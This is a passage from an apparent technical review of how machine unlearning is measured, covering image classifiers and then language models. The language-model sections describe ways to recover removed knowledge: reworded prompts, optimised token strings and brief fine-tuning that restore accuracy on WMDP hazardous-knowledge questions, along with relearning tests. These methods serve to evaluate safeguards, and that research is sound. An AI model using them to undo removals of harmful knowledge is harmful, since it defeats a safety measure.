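| POUR-D | 0.630 | 0.891 | 70.24 |
| POUR-P | 0.627 | 0.915 | 83.38 |
| SSD | 0.603 | 0.897 | 70.24 |
| SCRUB | 0.517 | 0.819 | 46.02 |
| Amnesiac | 0.087 | 0.786 | 74.68 |
| UNSIR | 0.017 | 0.044 | 54.18 |

A low CKA between an unlearned network and a retrained one doesn't mean that the unlearned network retains information about the forgotten class. SCRUB's features are less similar to a retrained network's than the original network's are, yet a probe recovers almost exactly as much from them as from a retrained network's. POUR-P has one of the highest similarities among the unlearned networks and also the highest probe accuracy. CKA detects that features differ from those retraining would produce, but another test is needed to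 tell whether the difference is leftover information about the class.

Yong and colleagues therefore looked for where the differences lie. They calculated CKA separately along the direction in which retraining moves the forgotten class's average features, and for everything else. For the original network and both versions of POUR, similarity was unusually low along this direction and unusually high elsewhere. Comparisons with random directions and with the directions in which retrained networks differ from each other make chance an unlikely explanation. Overall CKA stayed close to the value for everything else. This is the same weakness CKA showed in the two-feature example, now in real networks, though the pattern was less clear for SSD and SCRUB.

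They also compared the direction of the average shift, which would detect the network from their proof. SCRUB moved the forgotten images in nearly the same direction as retraining did, with a cosine of 0.925. On the retained images, its cosine was −0.280, compared with 0.543 for the held-out retrained network. SCRUB therefore changed the features of the retained classes in a way that retraining would not have, even though its accuracy on them was 98.98%.

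The audit is deliberately one-sided. A network outside the interval differs from the retrained ones by more than chance would explain. A network inside it has only passed this particular comparison, and may still contain information in a direction too weak to affect CKA. Passing is therefore no proof of forgetting, just as failing is no proof of remembering. (Whether unlearning should aim to match a retrained network at all is a separate question.)

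The interval also depends on the training recipe. Yong and colleagues started their CIFAR-10 networks from weights pre-trained on CIFAR-100. If all ten retrained networks began from the same weights, they may resemble one another more than randomly initialized networks would, so the interval may be too strict for other settings.

Training the ten networks took just under an hour on one A100 graphics processor. For larger datasets and other types of network, Yong and colleagues used only one retrained network and treated those comparisons as qualitative. On ImageNet-1K, one retraining run in *Are We Truly Forgetting?* took 78 hours, so ten would have taken about a month on the same hardware.

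## Comparison with a model that never saw the data

A new head can recognise a class more accurately from the features of a network that never trained on that class than from those of the original network. Gao and colleagues found this when they removed single classes from CIFAR-100. A linear probe correctly classified 85.20% of the forgotten test images using the retrained network's features, 75.00% using the original network's, and between 67.00% and 79.00% using those of the seven unlearned networks.

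A network retrained without a class can still have features that identify that class, so finding such features doesn't prove that a network has retained what it learned from the class's data. This complicates every test that looks for leftover features, and people disagree about what follows from it.

### Why a probe works without the class

Gao and colleagues attribute the result to transfer from other classes. A network that distinguishes trout, sharks, rays and flatfish must respond to fins and water, and a new head can use the same features to recognise aquarium fish.

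CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 groups of five related classes, so when one class is removed, the other four in its group stay in the training data. In the ten-class experiments, the researchers removed two whole groups at a time, such as all the trees and all the flowers. Probe accuracy was then only 60.94% for the retrained network but still 75.90% for the original. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different classes, but the drop is what one would expect if the related classes had supplied most of the useful features.

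Transfer explains why the retrained network's score is high, but not why it is higher than the original's. This may be partly because accuracy on one class counts misses but ignores false alarms. Compared with the original network's probe, the retrained network's probe got about 10 more of the 100 test images from the forgotten class right, but about 44 fewer of the 9,900 others, so it may just have labelled more images as the forgotten class.

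Neural collapse could cause this. The original network clusters its features for training images of the same class tightly, so a new head learns a small region for the class and misses test images that fall outside it. The retrained network never fitted those images, so its features for them are as scattered as its features for test images, and the head learns a larger region. Gao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

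Subtracting the retrained network's probe accuracy from the original's gives an estimate of how much training on a class adds to what a linear head can read:

| Classes removed | Original (%) | Retrained (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one | 94.02 | 77.35 | 16.67 |
| CIFAR-10, three | 94.00 | 67.33 | 26.67 |
| CIFAR-100, one | 75.00 | 85.20 | −10.20 |
| CIFAR-100, ten | 75.90 | 60.94 | 14.96 |
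| Tiny-ImageNet, one | 60.80 | 46.40 | 14.40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, twenty | 66.08 | 30.36 | 35.72 |

With twenty classes of Tiny-ImageNet, there is a wide gap in which a probe can detect leftover knowledge, but with one class of CIFAR-100 there is none. Random labels even raised probe accuracy on the CIFAR-100 class to 79.00%, and SalUn raised it to 77.80%, but these increases don't show that the methods taught the network more about the class.

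The size of the negative difference is uncertain because it comes from five classes with 100 test images each, and the original network's probe accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.64 points between classes. The differences in the other five rows are all in the expected direction.

### Three values for the same reference

If a probe score means little without a retrained network's score for comparison, the retrained network's score needs to be reliable. Three papers report very different scores for a ResNet-18 never trained on one class of CIFAR-10.

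| | Jeon and colleagues | Yong and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a new head (%) | At most 41 | 45.14 | 77.35 |
| Network's starting weights | Random | Pre-trained on CIFAR-100 | Random |
| Images for training the new head | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Forgotten class | One class | Airplanes | Each of the ten in turn |
| Images used for the score | Test images | The forget set | Test images |

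Jeon and colleagues got a low value because they trained their new head on only about 100 images of the forgotten class instead of 5,000.

Yong and colleagues used all the data and still got a value 32 points below that of Gao and colleagues. Several of the differences in the table can't explain this:

- **The choice of class** matters too little. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the standard deviation between classes was 4.55 points.
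- **Pre-training on CIFAR-100** should help a new head, because it exposes the network to more kinds of objects.
- **Scoring on the forget set** should help as well, because the new head trained on those very images.

The most likely cause is that Yong and colleagues trained the new head by gradient descent for only ten passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.001. A retrained network probably represents the missing class in directions where its features vary little, and gradient descent learns such directions slowly. If so, a longer run would have recovered more. Differences in how the two groups trained the networks themselves may also contribute, and only an experiment that changes one setting at a time could determine the cause.

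Yong and colleagues infer from their values that retraining leaves the missing class no longer linearly separable, while Gao and colleagues infer from theirs that it stays separable. The second conclusion is better supported, because one successful linear head shows that the class is separable, while a failed one may only need more training.

Results in other papers also vary. Lee and colleagues measured 44.40% for a retrained network on CIFAR-10, and *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* reports 91.8%.

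A raw probe accuracy from one paper therefore can't serve as a standard in another. Even distances from each paper's own reference are hard to compare, because the original network's distance from that reference also varies. UNSIR was 7.94 points above the retrained network in the experiments of Gao and colleagues and 9.04 points above it in those of Yong and colleagues. The original network was 16.67 points above the retrained network in the first paper and 53.06 in the second, so UNSIR kept about half of the gap in one and a sixth of it in the other.

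Retrained networks also vary within a single protocol. In the ten-network audit, Yong and colleagues tested whether another retrained network had moved the forgotten images' average features in the usual direction. The network fell outside the reference interval in 17.96% of the resamples, so the result was inconclusive even though a retrained network has, by definition, forgotten perfectly.

### When the reference has seen the class after all

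Many networks start from pre-trained weights. Gao and colleagues repeated their experiments with a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. Their "retrained" model started from the same weights and skipped the forgotten class only during fine-tuning. With one CIFAR-10 class removed, a probe on the retrained model reached 97.71%, nearly the same as the 98.17% on the original.

ImageNet contains airliners, trucks and many breeds of dog, so this network had seen most of the CIFAR-10 classes in other photographs. The problem is worse for Tiny-ImageNet, whose images come from ImageNet itself. A probe there reached 81.44% on twenty forgotten classes, compared with 85.68% for the original. For these transformers, the reference shows only the effect of skipping the class in the last stage of training, not what a network with no knowledge of the class would look like.

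Yong and colleagues suggest a similar reference for large pre-trained models when the deleted data comes only from a later stage of training. The reference is the released model after repeating the later training without the deleted examples. They point out that this doesn't help with deletions from the pre-training data.

### Untraining and unlearning

Part of the disagreement comes from using "unlearning" for two different goals. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose using "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, and "unlearning", in a narrower sense, for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent.

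Suppose a company wants to delete 500 of its 5,000 frog photographs. After perfect untraining, the network still recognises frogs because it learned from the other 4,500. If the company instead supplies the 500 photographs as examples of what it wants the network to forget, perfect unlearning removes what the network learned from all 5,000.

Untraining has an established definition, which Neel and colleagues published in 2021. Let A(D) be the weights that training produces from the data D, let S be the forget set, and let U be the procedure that removes it. U succeeds if, for every set R of possible weights,

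Pr[A(D without S) in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) in R] + δ

and if the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The numbers ε and δ set the tolerance. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 1.105 times as likely for one kind of network as for the other. Because the condition applies in both directions, a network that contains too little about the deleted data fails it too.

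Like the definition by Golatkar and colleagues, this one concerns only what the examples added. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate that with a memorisation score from earlier work by Feldman:

memorisation = Pr[correct after training with the example] − Pr[correct after training without it]

An ordinary frog photograph might score 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03. A cat photograph labelled "chair" might score close to 1, because a network would not predict "chair" for that photograph unless it had trained on this label. Untraining should change the network's answer for the cat photograph but not for the frog photograph.

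For unlearning they sketch a parallel definition, in which the result has to be indistinguishable from

A(D without S_full)

where S_full contains every example of the concept in the training data, including those outside the forget set. In practice, nobody may be able to list S_full. It is clear enough for "frog" in CIFAR-10, but much less so for "toxic language" in a collection of web pages.

If the forget set contains every example of the concept, S equals S_full and the two goals are the same. This is the case in the usual experiments on class unlearning with networks trained from scratch. Under either definition, a network that has forgotten a CIFAR-100 class may therefore have a probe accuracy of 85.20%, because the reference has that accuracy.

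Untraining and unlearning again need different reference models for the pre-trained transformers. A forget set with all the airplanes in CIFAR-10 does not include the airplanes in ImageNet. A probe accuracy of 97.71% is therefore the right target for untraining, but the reference model for unlearning would also have to be pre-trained without airplanes and would probably score lower.

### Three standards for the same networks

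Even the stricter of these definitions uses retraining as its target. Some people want a weaker or stronger standard than that, so at least three are in use.

Suppressing the outputs is enough when users see only the network's answers. Yong and colleagues argue against relying on output measures alone, but accept that these measures may be enough in practice against such users. Suppression is easy to do and needn't harm the features of other classes, but it offers no protection once someone obtains the weights or features.

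Matching a retrained network is a suitable goal when people want their data removed. Someone who has her photographs deleted can reasonably ask that they no longer influence the network, but not that it lose features it would have learned from other people's photographs. Under this goal, keeping too little information about a class is also a fault, because an outsider can tell which class the owner removed if the network represents it much worse than a retrained network would.

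Removing the ability itself suits an owner who worries about what a network can do, whatever data the ability came from. A network that can still be easily adapted to a harmful use remains a concern for this owner, even if a network retrained without the data could be too. Gao and colleagues take this view of features and look for methods that score below the retrained network.

The table applies the standards to four networks from their experiments on one class of CIFAR-10. The third is UNSIR with a head tied to the class means.

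| Network | Own head (%) | New head (%) | Suppressing outputs | Matching retraining | Removing the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | Succeeds | Fails, 15 points too high | Fails |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 74.79 | Succeeds | Close on this test | Fails |
| UNSIR, class-mean head | 12.91 | 31.16 | Falls just short | Fails, 46 points too low | Comes closest |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 77.35 | Succeeds | The reference | Fails |

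A different network does best under each standard, and even the retrained network fails the last one. SalUn and the class-mean version of UNSIR fall on opposite sides of the retrained network's value, so reporting only the size of the gap would hide that difference.

SCRUB closely matches retraining on this test, but in the experiments of Yong and colleagues, it moved the average features of the retained images 4.6 times as far as retraining did.

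### How far below retraining a method can go

Gao and colleagues tested class-mean heads with five methods in six settings, and 19 of the 30 probe accuracies are below the retrained network's. All five methods score below the retrained network for one class of CIFAR-100 and for one class of Tiny-ImageNet. For twenty classes of Tiny-ImageNet, where the retrained network scores only 30.36%, UNSIR alone scores lower, at 23.02%.

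The results for a single CIFAR-100 class are also the least impressive, because the retrained reference model scores higher there than the original network. The class-mean version of SalUn reached 59.40%, which is 25.80 points below the retrained model but only 15.60 points below the original.

UNSIR gives better evidence, since it is below the reference in all six settings. On the kept classes of CIFAR-10, the network's own head was slightly less accurate than the retrained network (91.79% compared with 94.74%). On twenty classes of Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 61.34% and 66.38%.

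The class-mean heads removed more with the pre-trained transformer than with most ResNets. For ten classes of CIFAR-100, the class-mean version of SalUn had a probe accuracy of 34.70% on the forgotten classes, far below the retrained network's 87.82%. A method can therefore remove much of what transfers from other data, although here probe accuracy on the kept classes was also about five points lower than the retrained network's (85.37% compared with 90.13%).

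Under this standard, it is also not obvious how much forgetting is enough. Features that recognise wolves help with dogs, so a network that can't recognise wolves at all, even with a new head, will probably be worse at recognising dogs. An owner who wants to preserve accuracy on dogs has to decide how much knowledge of wolves is acceptable, and can no longer use the retrained network to set that limit.

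### Negative scores and a movable zero

The same disagreement affects negative values of the information difference index (IDI), which Jeon and colleagues call "over-unlearning". On CIFAR-10, resetting the last ten layers to random weights and training them again without the forgotten class gave an IDI of −0.349. People who want to match retraining would count this as an error, while those who want the ability gone would count it as a success if the kept classes still work. Test accuracy was 93.61%, about two points below the retrained network's.

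Jeon and colleagues also propose a version for owners who can't afford to retrain, which uses some other unlearned network as the reference. If that network has an IDI of s on the usual scale, each score changes to

new IDI = (IDI − s) / (1 − s)

As long as s is below 1, this keeps the order of the methods but moves the zero point. Jeon and colleagues report that SCRUB's IDI on CIFAR-10 rises from −0.056 against the retrained network to 0.217 against the network whose last ten layers they had trained again. On CIFAR-100, the IDI of a network with its last five layers trained again falls from 0.064 against the retrained network to −0.245 against one that they had fine-tuned at a high learning rate.

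The same features can therefore count as too much or too little forgetting. Without a retrained network to compare against, the index can still rank methods, but its sign no longer shows whether a method has forgotten as much as retraining would.

### When nothing can match retraining

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that matching a retrained network is sometimes impossible. They consider networks trained in several stages on different kinds of data. No unlearning method can match retraining for every order of the stages if it works only with the forget set and doesn't know which order was used.

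A model with a single weight shows how order can cause this. Suppose each stage trains the weight until it equals a target value. The target is 0 for stage A, 2 for stage B, and 1 for F, the stage to be forgotten.

| Order of training | Final weight | Weight after retraining without F |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, F | 1 | 2 |
| B, A, F | 1 | 0 |

Both models trained on the same data and end with a weight of 1. An unlearning method that receives only this weight and the data for F gets the same input in both cases, so it can't return 2 in one and 0 in the other. In this example, even adding the data for A and B wouldn't help unless the method also received their order. Later stages overwrite earlier ones less completely in real networks, but they still change what the network retains from them.

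The result does not rule out methods that use the training history, and retraining is always possible in principle. It matters little for the ResNets that Gao and colleagues trained from scratch, because these saw all their classes mixed together in one stage. It is more relevant to networks that learned a source task before a target task, like those of Koh and colleagues, and to models pre-trained and then fine-tuned several times. For these, a failure to match retraining may reflect a problem with that goal as well as with the method.

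### Where the forgotten images go

A network's answers alone allow a finer comparison with a retrained network than forget accuracy does. A network that has never seen a truck must give each truck one of the nine other labels, and it will tend to choose similar classes, such as "automobile". Forget accuracy doesn't measure this pattern, because it is zero whichever wrong labels the network gives.

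Suppose a retrained network labels 80% of trucks as automobiles, 10% as ships and 10% as airplanes. A network unlearned with random labels might instead give each of the nine other classes about 11% of the trucks. Both networks have a forget accuracy of 0%, but about 69% of the second network's answers would have to change for its shares to match those of the first.

The output divergences that Jeon and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. Random labels had the largest of the six divergences, and head distillation, which keeps the original network's second choices, had the second smallest. Divergence depends on the full probabilities, so differences in confidence may explain some of the gap.

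An unlearning method can also be designed to produce the right pattern directly. COLA+, a version of COLA for deleting individual images, gives each forgotten image the wrong label that the original network ranks highest, then groups it with images of that class. Jeon and colleagues apply this label while training the feature extractor, so the features have to change too.

Comparing a network's wrong answers on the forgotten images with a retrained network's can expose a method that assigns those images to random classes, which a retrained network wouldn't do. But if a method uses a new last layer to give the original network's second choices, the comparison won't expose it, even though the features below that layer haven't changed, because a retrained network would often give the same answers.

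## Language models: low test scores and knowledge that remains

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a linear output layer turns the hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These two parts correspond to the feature extractor and head of an image classifier, but a token isn't like a class that someone might want to delete, because many facts share the same token. For example, suppressing "1948" in the output layer to hide the year the World Health Organization was founded would also damage facts about other things founded that year. The simplest forms of last-layer fooling therefore don't work on language models.

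A low score can still mislead, because the model may have lost the ability to write properly or may still state the fact in different words. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example of each. After gradient ascent, one model answered with the word "always" over and over. Another still named English as the language in which an invented author writes, although the probability of its original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06.

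### What takes the place of source-task accuracy

Researchers usually measure how well a model answers questions about the forgotten topic. Three benchmarks are common:

- **TOFU** has questions about 200 invented authors, so a model can know the answers only if someone trained it on them.
- **MUSE** tests whether a model can continue news articles or books word for word and answer questions about them.
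- **WMDP** has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on harmful knowledge, by the count in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025). Guessing gives 25%.

Researchers rarely have a retrained model for comparison because, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) explains, retraining a modern language model takes too much computation. The exceptions are mostly benchmarks like TOFU, where the facts come from a short fine-tuning stage that researchers can repeat with those facts left out.

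### Which layers change

The closest parallel to a last-layer change that makes source-task accuracy misleading is a change confined to the late layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared hidden states before and after unlearning and found that they were nearly identical in the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only after that.

Other unlearning methods change earlier layers. RMU, one of the best known, pushes the hidden states at chosen layers towards a random direction on text about the forbidden topic and leaves them unchanged on other text. *Representational Inertia* (2026) put single layers of the original model back into an RMU model. Restoring only layer 6 raised accuracy to 63%, and restoring only layer 7 raised it to 62%. If RMU had destroyed knowledge stored only in layer 6, restoring layer 7 could not have brought it back. But the restored layers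 come from the original model and could supply the answers themselves, so the study also tested whether knowledge could be recovered without them. It recovered only part of the knowledge, and how much depended on the unlearning method.

Changing a late layer doesn't always lower the score. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), unlearning at layer 30 left accuracy on the forget set at 86.0%, about the same as before. In class unlearning, by contrast, changing the head is nearly always enough to lower the score.

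### Rephrased questions and answer probabilities

A model that retains an answer but no longer gives it in the expected form might still give it in response to a reworded question. Jang, Hossain and colleagues tested this for eight unlearning methods on models from three families in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (ICML workshop, 2025).

Before unlearning, one of the models answered 66.5% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. After either RMU or another method called ELM, it got about 30% right. The RMU model gave a valid letter from A to D only 37% of the time, and 39% of those answers were right. It might still have known the other answers and merely failed to format them. To check, the researchers took the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer. On questions where the RMU model had given no valid letter, this was right 25.2%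 of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Across all methods, scores based on probabilities closely matched scores based on the written answers. Jang and colleagues conclude that formatting generally doesn't hide the models' knowledge. Part of the match is automatic, because any valid letter the model writes is also the most probable of the four. The evidence therefore comes from the invalid answers, and for RMU it counts against the idea that formatting hides knowledge. Knowledge could still be suppressed deeper in the model, since the letter probabilities are also outputs.

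ELM nearly always gave a valid letter, and one kind of rephrasing raised its accuracy to 57.3%. The added text had nothing to do with biology, so it can't have taught the model the answers. No other method showed a comparable rise, but four of them had also lost general ability, which may be why rephrasing didn't help.

A simpler test is to change the order of the answer options. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) ran this test on unlearned models that process both images and text, with a retrained model for comparison. Of the science questions the unlearned models got wrong in the original order, they answered 25% correctly in all the other orders, compared with 6% for the retrained model. On a second benchmark the figures were 9% and 7%, so there was almost no sign of hidden answers.

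### What the hidden states contain

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove a version of last-layer fooling for language models. An image classifier has many feature directions with no effect on the scores, but a language model's output layer usually has far more tokens than features, so there may be no such direction. The proof therefore uses a direction v that has almost no effect on the output probabilities. Moving the hidden state one unit along v changes every token's score by the same amount to within ε, and softmax cancels the shared amount.

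Let S be the secret fact and μ the average position of the hidden state along v for each value of S. Suppose that random variation with variance τ² blurs this position. Then

information about S in the hidden state ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

information about S in the next token ≤ ε² × variance of μ

N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, which equals its variance if μ is normal. For a normal μ with variance 9, τ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the hidden state contains at least 1.66 bits about the secret, and the next token contains at most 0.0013 bits. The first bound doesn't depend on the output layer, and the second can be made arbitrarily small. Like the proofs for image classifiers, this proves only that such models can exist.

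To test real models, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output layer on the hidden states at each layer, using 80% of the forget set, and had it write answers to the other 20%. On all three benchmarks, these answers often contained more of the forgotten content than the models' own answers did. This was also true of models unlearned with RMU, in which linear probes that only choose among the answer options had found almost nothing.

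The new output layer is a very powerful probe, with more than a hundred million weights. It might learn some of the content from the training questions, especially if questions about the same invented author appear in both the training and test sets. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare it with each model's own output, but comparing it with the same probe on a model that never saw the data would be more informative.

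Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, include such a model and train no probe at all. Their score, UDS, takes four steps:

1. Give the original model a question with its answer, and record the log-probability of the answer.
2. Replace the hidden states at one layer with those of a model trained without the forgotten facts, and measure how far the log-probability drops.
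3. Do the same with hidden states from the unlearned model.
4. Divide the second drop by the first, limit the result to between 0 and 1, and average over layers, giving more weight to those with a large first drop.

Suppose the drops at two layers are 0.5 and 2.0 with the model that never saw the facts, and 0.1 and 1.5 with the unlearned model. The score is then (0.1 + 1.5)/(0.5 + 2.0) = 0.64. A score of 1 means the unlearned model's hidden states help no more than those of the model that never saw the facts. To check the score, Lee, Kim and Jo applied it to models trained without 10% and 50% of the forget set, and got 0.15 and 0.50.

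They also compared 20 measures by how well each separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it, using a test design from *OpenUnlearning* (2025). A measure that always ranks the two groups correctly scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5. UDS scored 0.971 and CKA 0.648. Truth Ratio, an output measure that uses only the probabilities of right and wrong answers, scored 0.947. All 60 models came from ordinary training and none had been trained to suppress knowledge, so these scores don't show that output measures are nearly as good as UDS at detecting suppressed knowledge.

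### Matching a model that never saw the data

If a model's outputs exactly match those of a model that never saw the forget set, no question can distinguish the two. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether the first model can still relearn the forget set faster than the second. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text and another on the English text alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost the same.

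When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned about as slowly as the English-only one. The head start must therefore have come from weights that had once been trained on Korean, not from copying the outputs. The result was the same when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division.

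This is good evidence that an ability can be easy to restore even when the model's outputs are perfect. A possible remedy is to unlearn first and then train a fresh network to copy the result. In the same study, this made relearning much slower for three standard unlearning methods, but training the fresh network takes a lot of computation.

### When the test teaches the model

Most fine-tuning tests have no such controls. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of them may teach the model what it was supposed to have forgotten, or succeed because of accidental features of the questions. In either case, a rise in accuracy after fine-tuning isn't evidence that the knowledge was still there.

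Their first experiment used Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU's fictional authors were invented. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 authors and fine-tuned the model on 100 to 500 of these questions. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, even though the model had never been trained on the facts needed to answer them. The questions must therefore contain patterns that help with guessing. If the right option tends to be the longest, for example, a model can learn this from questions about some authors and apply it to the rest.

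To test relearning, Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on a small part of MUSE's news articles and measured how closely the models could then continue the articles in the forget set. The original model scored 56.3, and a model unlearned with a method called SimNPO scored 78.9 after relearning. Relearning must have done more than uncover old knowledge here, because the relearned model reproduced the articles better than the original did.

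Prompts can carry information too. In an earlier attack by other researchers, a computer searched for a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate the information needed for this as

1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the string can hold about 1,500 bits, so it could in principle contain the answers. Guessing already gives 25%, so a hint worth about 380 bits would be enough. But this doesn't show that the string does contain the answers. The search used fewer than ten questions, so any answers to the others must have come from the models involved.

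Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used it and seven questions to search for a string. When they gave the string to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as a sign that the string carried knowledge from the trained model to the original. Another possible explanation is that the string helped the original model use knowledge it already had. Searching for a string with the original model alone would help to tell these explanations apart.

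Their last argument is that scores depend on the form of the answer. With an optimised string, the unlearned model got 53.9% when they scored the letter it chose, but 26.3% when they scored the text of its answer. The ranking of methods also depended on the form. When models had to write out the answer, one unlearning method tended to make the correct answer easier to produce than it was for the original model.

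Feng and colleagues propose two principles. A test should add as little information to the model as possible, and it should cover the ways in which people will really use the model. They recommend that researchers:

- state how much information a test may add,
- report results for several question formats,
- include tests for memorised text, where a positive result is strong evidence of failure but a negative one proves little.

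They tested few methods and only academic benchmarks, so their results show that these problems exist but not how common they are. The objection also doesn't apply equally to all evidence. Feng and colleagues cite an RMU model whose accuracy rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after very brief fine-tuning on material outside the forget set. That little text can hardly have taught it the answers to more than a thousand questions.

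### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already proposed a design that avoids most of this problem. They start from a strict definition. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the model's weights and U the unlearning procedure. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

If the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

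Researchers can't directly measure whether knowledge remains in a model's weights after unlearning, so they split the facts to be unlearned at random into two groups, T and V. The facts must be independent, so that knowing those in T doesn't help anyone guess those in V. The researchers make the model unlearn both groups, fine-tune it on T alone, and test it on V. If accuracy on V returns, the facts in V must have stayed in the weights.

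Each of their datasets had 785 facts, with 628 in T and 157 in V. Three datasets covered things that Llama 3 had learned in pre-training: the years of historical events, general exam knowledge, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicate questions. They report a recovery rate:

accuracy on V of the unlearned model after fine-tuning on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same fine-tuning

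The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, at settings that reduced general ability only slightly. The rate overstates recovery somewhat because it includes correct guesses. If the original model's accuracy is 70%, random guessing gives a recovery rate of 36%, and a rate of 88% closes about 81% of the gap between guessing and the original. Most of the knowledge remained even after accounting for guessing. The design also recovered most of the lost accuracy from the RMU model that the method's developers had released, in which linear probes find nothing.

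The fourth dataset consisted of random birth years for invented people, which the researchers first had to teach the model. This let them run the control needed to address Feng and colleagues' objection: they trained on T a model that had not been taught any of the birth years. It reached at most 31.2% on V, slightly above the 25% expected by chance, so training on T taught it almost nothing about V.

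Two of the three methods seemed to remove the birth years, with recovery rates below 35%, but RMU's rate was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts from fine-tuning are stored more superficially and easier to remove. Invented facts allow a proper control, but success in removing them may not carry over to what a model learned in pre-training.

Researchers have to build such datasets carefully. An earlier version of the birth-year dataset listed a few names twice, with different years, and training on T appeared to recover the facts in V. After Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for the same two methods.

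To check that the test can find hidden facts, the researchers made a model that certainly had some. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of those years by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten years fell to 35%, and training on T brought it back to 83%. The test could still miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a different part of the network, because uncovering the facts in T would then not uncover those in V.

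### Methods that resist the test

Later studies use this design, but they don't all define recovery the same way. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* defines it as accuracy after fine-tuning minus accuracy before. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used the design to test newer methods. The table shows accuracy on V in per cent, before and after fine-tuning on T.

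| Method | Years, before | Years, after | WMDP cybersecurity, before | WMDP cybersecurity, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4 | – | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 32.7 | 39.4 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 30.9 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MLP Breaking trains some of the model's internal outputs to be perpendicular to their original values. CIR and MCU keep the change away from the directions in which the model's internal values vary most. Combining all three worked best and hardly affected general knowledge.

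These results also help to answer Feng and colleagues. If training on T had taught the model the facts in V, accuracy should have risen for every method. It rose by only about five points for the best method, so this can hardly explain the rise of 26 to 31 points for RMU.

It's less clear that the best method removed the facts. Xiao and colleagues explain its success with a formula for how much of the unlearning gets reversed along each direction:

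share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² t)

Here σ² is the variance along the direction, t is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If the variance is a hundred times smaller, reversal takes a hundred times as many steps. Badly scaled features slow learning in image classifiers in the same way, even though all the information can still be present. Xiao and colleagues also argue that longer training wouldn't reliably restore these directions, but low accuracy after one kind of fine-tuning isn't enough to tell whether they are right.

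*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports similar resistance with a different method. After fine-tuning on two of five forgotten topics, its model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions about the other three. After five times as many fine-tuning steps, it correctly answered 9.

### Spurious forgetting

Language models can also lose an old skill by accident while keeping the knowledge behind it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call this "spurious forgetting" and distinguish a model's knowledge from its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of task.

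In one experiment, researchers trained a new model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then on questions about the same people. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 other people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

To find out whether the facts were gone, they fine-tuned the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, much as Deeb and Roger did. This restored accuracy to nearly 100% after the first 150 steps, and to 96% at the end of the second task. Someone's exact date of birth can't be guessed from other people's, so the model must have kept most of what it knew.

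The first 150 steps of the new training mostly reversed changes from when the model learned to answer the old questions. The lowest layers played a large part in this, and the last layer was not the cause of the low accuracy. Freezing the lowest layers during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the other techniques that Zheng, Cai and colleagues tried reached at most 22%.
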